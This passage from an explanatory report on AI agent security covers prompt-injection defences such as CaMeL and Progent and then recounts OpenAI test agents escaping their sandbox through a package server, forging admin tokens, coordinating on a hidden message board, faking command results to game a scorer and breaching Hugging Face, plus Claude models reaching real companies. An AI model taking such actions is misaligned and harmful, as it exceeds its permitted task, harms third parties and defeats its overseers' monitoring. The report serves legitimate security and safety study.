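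A limit that the signing service couldn't override would have reduced the losses. For example, if separate hardware had capped withdrawals at $100 million an hour, four hours of theft would have cost about $400 million. But customers would have to wait whenever genuine withdrawals exceeded the cap, which could cause a panic at an exchange.

Recovery has depended on companies that could freeze the stolen tokens. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, put the frozen amount at $2.7 billion to $3 billion in December, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026). Binance covered its customers' losses. It had hired outside firms to audit its systems but hadn't said when they would finish, so most public information about the cause still comes from Binance.

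### Agents that sign code and software releases

Git stores an author's name with each commit (a saved set of changes), but anyone can type any name there. Programmers sign commits to show that they came from someone who could use a particular key. GitHub marks a commit as "Verified" if the signature matches a key registered to the committer's account.

If Ana's agent signs with her key, its commits look the same as hers. A colleague who trusts her signature may review them less carefully, and after an incident nobody can tell from the signature who wrote the change. This can happen without the agent reading the key. Git allows commits to be signed with an SSH key, and if Ana signs hers that way, a malicious installation script in Docker Sandboxes could request a signature made with that key and create a commit that appears to be hers.

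Giving the agent a separate signing key lets a project tell the agent's commits from a person's. GitHub can also sign commits that an app makes through GitHub's API, under the app's own identity. The project can then require a person to approve the agent's changes before they reach the main branch. A valid signature from the agent doesn't show that the code is safe, because the agent may have followed a prompt injection in a bug report.

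Signing a release is riskier, since customers' computers may install it automatically. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into the system SolarWinds used to build its network management software. SolarWinds signed the resulting software with its genuine key, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Revoking a key or withdrawing a release can prevent further installations, but it doesn't undo what the program has already done.

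A coding agent shouldn't be able to request a release signature directly. It can propose a version, and a separate build service can sign it after a person has approved the source code. To catch tampering with the build, a second, independent service can build the same source and compare the hashes before the release is signed. This requires builds that give identical results each time, which takes extra work in many projects.

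A gradual release limits harm in the same way as a daily spending limit. If a company sends an update to 1% of a program's 100,000 users on the first day, a bad version reaches 1,000 computers before the company decides whether to continue. The agent shouldn't be able to change that percentage, and urgent security fixes may need a faster route that a person approves.

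## Permissions set for each task in CaMeL and Progent

A wallet can cap how much a hijacked agent spends, but most tools have no amount to cap. If Ana lets her agent send email, a prompt injection can make it send a client's file to a stranger through the same program and connection as her ordinary messages. An operating-system sandbox controls which files and network addresses a process can reach, so it can't block that message without also blocking her ordinary ones.

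CaMeL and Progent are research systems that check each tool call against the user's task. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from. Progent checks calls against a short list of rules that a language model writes for the task.

### How CaMeL plans before it reads

Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that CaMeL builds on a two-model design he proposed in 2023. A planner model decides on the steps but never reads untrusted data, which goes to a reader model that can't call tools.

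Suppose Ana asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and tells it that his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planner receives Ana's request and a description of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, opens the notes and stores the text in a variable. The planner doesn't receive the text.
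3. The reader finds Bob's address and the document's name in the notes.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Bob's address inherits the label of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy either allows the call or denies it and gives a reason.

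In simplified form, the planner's program might be:

```
notes = read_file("meeting-notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_reader("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's. They describe a piece of data, whereas Hardy's grant access to a resource.

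Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to email every client file to an outside address. The planner has already written the program without reading the notes, so the instruction can't add a step. But the reader reads the notes, and the attacker could trick it into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then send the requested document to the attacker. Willison's original design had this weakness, which CaMeL handles with labels. A policy can let the agent send email to addresses Ana already trusts and have it ask her about any other address that came from the notes.

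The attacker could instead change the document's name, so that Bob receives a list of salaries. A rule about trusted recipients would allow this because Bob's address is genuine. To block it, CaMeL needs a policy that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the document.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that these policies check each call on its own. A daily limit on emails, for example, would also need a record of earlier calls.

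### How Progent writes and changes its rules

A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on the messaging service Slack. If that account is called `alice`, one rule would be:

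```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. When a call is blocked, the agent by default receives an error message and can try something else.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything untrusted. In the example, these rules allow only a search for the email with the to-do list. Once the agent has read the list, it also needs to read other emails and post to Slack, so the model proposes new rules.

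Ordinary software decides whether a proposed rule change needs approval. The change takes effect automatically only if the current rules already allow every call that the new rules would allow. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula can be true, so the check covers every possible argument to a call.

Without approval, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink but not grow. Adding the Slack tool needs approval, but later restricting it to `alice` doesn't. If an injected email persuades the model to propose a rule that allows emailing a stranger, that rule also needs approval.

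The approver can be a person or an automatic setting. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. Permission to email the address in Ana's notes would need it, and she would have to notice if the address wasn't Bob's. CaMeL can leave her with the same decision when it finds an unfamiliar address.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 949 combinations of a task and an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results with its own tests of an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reruns CaMeL on the banking tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and runs CaMeL in each one. It uses no policies, so only the separation between planner and reader protects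 the agents.

In the table, an arrow leads from the undefended agent to the defended one. Garby and colleagues didn't report an undefended agent.

| System and model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4o | 83.0% → 53.6% | 57.7% → 0% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-4.1, several agents | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
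| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.5, several agents | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0% → 0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL without policies, Claude Fable 5, several agents | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2, banking only | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2, banking only | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | Garby and colleagues |
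| Progent, GPT-4o | About the same | 39.9% → 1.0% | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, Claude Sonnet 4 | About the same | 6.8% → 0.5% | Shi and colleagues |

The two undefended GPT-4o agents had quite different attack rates, so each result is best compared with its own baseline. Shi and colleagues left out two of AgentDojo's attacks and corrected the scoring of a third, which may explain part of the difference.

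CaMeL fails many tasks because the planner has to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a file later shows that the task needs another step, the program can't add it. Stronger models seem to plan for more of these cases, since GPT-4.1 lost 40 percentage points and GPT-5.5 lost 13. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

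The policies also cut the share of tasks completed in the banking tests from 66.7% to 37.5%, although these figures come from only 16 tasks, each run three times. Across GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 succeeded with them, so most of the protection in these tests came from planning first. In about two thirds of the banking cases, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written for the user's task.

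CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to figures from Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Shi and colleagues don't report the overhead of Progent, which needs extra model calls to write and update its rules.

The table shows Progent's results when every proposed rule change was approved, to imitate a careless user. With the initial rules and no changes, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Users who approve nearly every permission prompt may do worse.

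*Bounded Agents* (2026) retested Progent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and handwritten rules, and no attack succeeded. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL and Progent on the same cases. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59 of the tasks, but at least 20 of the attacks succeeded.

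AgentDojo has become too easy a test to establish how safe a defence is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped all its attacks on GPT-4o by having a model remove suspicious text from tool results, and the agent still completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. With no defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of the benchmark. Yet some of Trajectory Labs' injections worked on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The better argument for CaMeL is its design, because even a new injection can't add a step to a program the planner has already written.

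### Gaps in the tracking

That argument depends on the interpreter labelling everything correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, removes the mark if the balance is low, and then emails anyone still marked. When the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs, so CaMeL doesn't record that the mark depends on the secret balance. It allows the email, which reveals that the customer is rich.

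CaMeL retries programs that fail. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of secret data, and CaMeL doesn't track that bit from one attempt to the next. Enough retries could leak a whole secret this way.

A plan can also be so general that it gives no protection. One banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In a test without policies, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, which let the attacker choose the actions through the file.

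Garby and colleagues built their own system, RANDORI, on a small programming language whose data-tracking rules they proved correct. Its planner tests the program on simulated data before running it on the real account, and can approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Data tracking can identify the file as the source of the payment details but can't detect that they are false.

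### Data that becomes an instruction for another agent

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, after planting an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their original plans. But the coordinator put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added the email to its program.

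Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data to the next agent separately, so that agent's planner never reads the data. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against it with any of the five models. GPT-5.5's task completion fell from 73.2% to 66.0%, while Fable 5's barely changed. So far, the method covers only groups in which each agent takes requests from a single parent.

IsolateGPT, an earlier system, gives each tool its own model and uses a central hub to plan and assign tasks. Rashidi reports that it added less than 30% overhead on most queries tested. Isolation can also make tasks fail. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, found that IsolateGPT's success rate fell by up to 34% on tasks that needed several tools. They also attacked it successfully by planting text in a database it searched.

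### Can a general agent have least privilege?

Least privilege is hard to apply to a general agent because the right permissions change with each request, as in Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example. When the user adds a second task, the harness could safely work out new permissions by clearing the conversation first, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Agents don't reliably limit themselves either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

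*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make the rule easier to apply. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the task. Progent's first set of rules supports this, since it was based only on the user's request and stopped most attacks.

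Many AgentDojo requests state their goal clearly, though, and real ones may not. If Ana types "get things ready for Thursday", a model would have to guess whether that includes emailing clients. If it grants too few permissions, the agent can't finish the task, and if it grants too many, an injected instruction could do more harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that permissions will have to change during a task, but recommends requiring explicit authorisation for any increase.

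Another reply is to set rules for the whole organisation that don't depend on the task. SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, gives each agent, tool and database a security label and uses fixed rules to control how information flows between them. A company could, for example, block anything in a confidential database from reaching a tool that posts online. SEAgent stopped every attack in its AgentDojo tests, and on separate benchmarks it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Progent also lets a company add fixed rules that the rules for a task can't override.

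Such rules don't require anyone to guess what Ana meant, but they have to permit everything any legitimate task needs. For example, a rule that keeps client files inside the company wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from sending one to the wrong colleague.

The remaining option is to build narrower agents. Willison describes a design in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only yes or no when asked if the file is relevant. An injection in a file can change that answer but can't make the sub-agent send anything. This works for sorting files, but not for the open-ended work that attracts people to agents such as OpenClaw. Those agents can install skills written by strangers or change their own code, and Pirch and colleagues conclude that some of their abilities are insecure by design.

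Company-wide rules with narrower task rules inside them seem practical for an office assistant with a few dozen well-described tools. It is much harder to write rules for an agent that keeps acquiring new tools, because somebody has to decide what each new tool may do.

### Wrong policies, harmful requests and arbitrary code

CaMeL and Progent enforce a policy even when it is wrong. CaMeL's users have to write and update their policies, which its designers acknowledge is a burden. Willison admits that after two decades of working on application security, he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's permissions system. In a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi found that every enforcement method assumed an honest policy author and none dealt with mistakes in writing the policy.

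Both systems also trust the user's request. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted in the instructions to steal credentials. CaMeL's planner could have written those steps into its program, and Progent's model could have written rules that allowed them. A fixed rule against sending credentials to outside addresses could still have blocked the theft.

As with Ana's shipping boxes, an attacker can persuade an agent to buy a worse product without breaking any rule. Shi and colleagues say Progent is not meant to stop such attacks, or attacks that change only the text the agent writes.

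Coding agents are a harder case because both systems need tools whose names and arguments reveal what they will do. A call to `send_email` shows the recipient, but `npm test` doesn't show what code will run. A Progent rule can allow or forbid the command but can't check which files the command opens. CaMeL's labels exist only in its interpreter, so they don't follow data into a program that a shell starts. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenHands, a software-development agent, but they used AgentDojo's office, travel and banking tasks.

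Agents that control a web browser pose a similar problem, since a rule about mouse clicks would mean little. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that the clicks produce. Checks on an agent that runs arbitrary code likewise have to happen at system calls and network requests, so the agent still needs a sandbox and a credential proxy even if every tool call passes a policy.

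## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets on its live site, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on a test of their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

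The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

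OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes a series of failed controls that began months before the break-in.

### A package server as an indirect exit

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them contact its own copy of JFrog Artifactory, a server that downloads software packages from the internet and stores them. An agent that could make Artifactory fetch an address the agent chose therefore had internet access, even though the sandbox made no forbidden connections.

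This made Artifactory a confused deputy. It also broke Lampson's confinement rule, because Artifactory was neither confined nor trustworthy.

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material and failed, but found it could write files there. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory.

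OpenAI also ran a web cache that gave some workloads filtered access to websites. Agents used it on the same day to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site, with login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. The cache therefore let agents change things on another company's site as well as read pages. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in.

### One credential for many workloads

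OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which allowed them to write files. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and began leaving their own, using Artifactory as a message board. The credential already permitted this, so they did not need to exploit a vulnerability.

Separate read-only credentials would have blocked these notes but not every way of passing messages. Artifactory kept a visible record of what agents had asked it to fetch, so some agents communicated by requesting pages with made-up names.

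OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that agents then put their messages in folder names, using a part of Artifactory that required no login. Removing a credential does little to restrict server functions that are open to anyone.

### How a signed access token works

On 26 June, agents turned their ordinary Artifactory access into administrator access by forging a token. Suppose Ana's company runs a similar package server. When her agent logs in, the server gives it a token like this:

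```
user: ana-agent
role: reader
signature: 7f3a91...
```

The server uses its private signing key to compute the signature from the other two lines. The agent sends the token with every request. The server checks that the signature matches the user and role, then allows any action the reader role permits.

The agent can read and edit the token. But if it changes `reader` to `admin`, the signature no longer matches, and the agent can't compute a valid new one without the private key. So the token is safe only if the server always checks the signature and the private key stays secret.

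| | The server accepts a bad signature | An attacker has the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A token with a false role and any signature | A copy of the private key |
| Whether the forged signature is valid | No | Yes |
| Whether a careful service would reject the token | Yes | No, unless it checks something besides the signature |
| How to repair it | Fix the check and cancel any tokens the server wrongly issued | Replace the key and reject everything signed with the old one |

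The June forgery exploited a faulty signature check in the Artifactory function that replaces old tokens with new ones. An agent gave the function a token that claimed administrator rights but had an invalid signature. Artifactory should have refused it, but instead issued a new administrator token with a valid signature. The new token would then pass signature checks in other parts of Artifactory, even if those checks worked correctly.

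Agents used this access to create administrator accounts of their own. They also installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server.

### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI had several chances to stop this before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
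- **5 July:** Artifactory had crashed the night before under the agents' traffic. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that could run commands.

After the July alert, OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the faulty token function. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board.

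OpenAI had repaired the flaw, but the new tests repeated the arrangement that had made it dangerous, placing agents skilled at finding vulnerabilities beside a server that could reach the internet. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog later credited OpenAI in its release notes with reporting eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory, so fixing one could not have made the server a safe boundary.

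### From exposed passwords to Hugging Face's live systems

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out through Artifactory, the package server, because the controls made an exception for it.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Their owners had exposed them by mistake, and the credentials still worked, so agents could use them to upload data to Hugging Face as those users.

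On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. When a Hugging Face worker processed it, the worker exposed its environment variables, which included credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. Agents later found a way to run their own commands on the workers.

These workers open files from strangers, so Hugging Face had to expect that someone would eventually take one over. The damage depended on what a worker could reach. In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrator access on several clusters (groups of computers managed together). They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code storage and internal messaging. A credential proxy could have stopped them from copying the workers' keys, though not from using them.

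Agents also opened a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the intruder altered public models or datasets, and that its published software was clean.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents had encrypted many of their files and commands. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and deciphered most of the encrypted material.

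### A signing key that the package server could read

On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to run code inside Artifactory. Artifactory signs its own tokens, so code running inside it could read the signing key. The agents copied the key and used it to forge an administrator token. This time the signature was valid, so even a perfect signature check would have accepted the token.

Hugging Face had the same weakness. On 12 July, an agent used signing material from Hugging Face's live systems to forge a token and download a private 731-megabyte file.

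The key stolen from OpenAI still worked after the agents that took it had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the key, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. They made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI had not replaced the key because it had not yet discovered the theft. If the key had been kept in a separate key service or hardware security module, the agents could not have copied it.

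### Containers that shared a kernel

Artifactory ran in containers. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the host's kernel to escape one of these containers and take control of the host. From there they reached other parts of OpenAI's research systems.

That day, agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of cloud credentials, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. Running the container inside a microVM would have prevented the agents from using this flaw to take over the host. Patching the flaw sooner would also have blocked this route, but would not have stopped an attack through an unpublished flaw.

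### How OpenAI discovered its role

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had cut the agents off by 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity on its own network. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, so OpenAI realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

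OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

### What the agents were trying to find

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

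OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group.

The agents also used cryptography to organise themselves. After one accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages. At least 19 published public keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The same error occurred in Artifactory in June.

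OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, but the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the answers. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They hoped Hugging Face held information that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

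Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most apparently wanted both. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Still, the scorer is the more convincing main motive because agents could already calculate the flags. This also means better protection of the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

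The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that its user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". At least one refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found commands with faked results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all of them appeared to be small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both could be true if the monitors use different records, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. An agent that controls the machine running its commands can fake their results, so investigators also need logs from outside that machine.

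The researchers had only six days with the data and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found no sign that the model had lied to them but couldn't rule this out.

### Unsolvable tasks, rewarded shortcuts or weak containment

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one (93/198 compared with 7/700).

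Some of these tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability, so an agent can succeed on those tasks only by cheating. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

OpenAI's review of the agents' training suggests that they kept going on unsolvable tasks, instead of reporting failure, because they had been rewarded for getting around obstacles. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

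OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. Sharing data with other agents without permission also rose sharply. This fits the idea that training taught the model to break rules, but it doesn't prove that these particular rewards caused the increases.

About 95% of the agents in the attack used the research model and 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares can't show which model was more likely to attack, because OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it launched with each model. A better test would run both models on the same tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, once with only solvable tasks and once with unsolvable ones.

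Training and unsolvable tasks may explain why the agents looked for a way out of the sandbox, but they could get out only because containment was weak and Artifactory provided a route. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't easily make every training task solvable at the scale it works on. Some agents will keep meeting tasks that tempt them to cheat, so the sandbox has to contain them when they try.

### OpenAI's changes to its test environment

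OpenAI blocked its research sandboxes' access to Artifactory on 20 July and later removed the server from that environment. It made several other changes, some of which were still in progress when it published its technical report:

| Weakness | OpenAI's change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the internet through Artifactory | OpenAI removed Artifactory. High-risk workloads can reach at most a service that provides cached web pages | That service could become another indirect exit, as the web cache did in May |
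| Containers shared a kernel | Every research workload must run in a microVM | A microVM doesn't restrict connections that the network rules allow |
| One exception in the network rules was enough to get out | Two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster | Both layers fail if they allow the same unsafe service |
| A compromised service could open new connections | Controls that stop workloads and services from changing their own network limits | Someone may configure these controls wrongly |
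| Staff saw warnings but let the tests continue | Monitors that read the models' reasoning and alert staff, who should pause a test if they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes | Staff may wrongly dismiss an alert |

The network changes matter most for this incident. On 9 July, two agents already controlled the virtual machines around their sandboxes, but one of them still needed Artifactory to reach the internet. Stronger isolation of the agents' code would not have blocked that route by itself.

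OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The 30-minute rule is as important as the alert, because the alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test. The on-call staff had declined to do that in June.

OpenAI doesn't specify in its plan where services will keep their signing keys. If another service can read its own key, an intruder who takes over that service could forge tokens again.

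### Would the safeguards in OpenAI's products have helped?

OpenAI argues that its commercial products are safer than the models in these tests. After the incident, it built a test of how often models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, Codex's instructions and harness reduced these attacks by a factor of more than 100, compared with the simpler instructions OpenAI gives research models.

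That would be a large improvement, but it might not be enough when thousands of agents can share what they find. If OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and 5% of them try to break out, a hundredfold reduction lowers that number from 1,000 to ten. If one of those ten succeeds and posts its method where the other agents can read it, the low starting rate gives much less protection. OpenAI's figure measures how often agents attack, not whether a sandbox would stop them.

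OpenAI reports that Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident record OpenAI tested, but does not give the number of records or the false alarm rate. Auto-review normally receives only requests to exceed the sandbox, and the agents' sandboxes allowed connections to Artifactory. The result therefore shows that Auto-review can flag such actions, but not that Codex would have sent it all of them.

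### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

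The earlier warnings support part of this argument. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over Artifactory, and it restarted the tests with a repaired version of the same server, so it could have foreseen another escape. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on another company, because that depends on how much its staff knew at the time about the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May.

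California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Even 80 violations would cost a defendant only $200,000, so the other demands probably matter more unless the court counts far more violations than that.

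The complaint says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases were cyberattacks, and nobody has separately confirmed them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also points to an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. If so, OpenAI's new monitors need the same protection from agents as its signing keys.

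OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's Claude models had also reached real companies from a test network. Other labs' problems don't show whether OpenAI's own precautions were adequate, and no court has yet ruled on the case.

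## Claude models that reached real companies from a test network

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) grouped the six runs into three incidents, none of which the three affected organisations had noticed. The earliest incident dated from April.

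The review missed some runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious. In September, Anthropic reported this in a longer assessment, where it also withdrew part of its July account.

### A prompt that wrongly ruled out the internet

All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the security company that also studied passwords written by models. In each one, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had turned off the filters its products use to block hacking, as is usual in such tests.

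The prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed. The prompt also didn't say which systems Claude could attack. The people running the tests relied on a description of a limit that didn't exist, whereas the user in the Replit case had relied on an instruction as if it were an enforced limit.

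The false statement that there was no internet also gave Claude a reason to mistake working websites for part of the exercise. The mistake is understandable, since test networks often contain realistic imitations of real services.

| Model | How it came to a real system | Effect |
|---|---|---|
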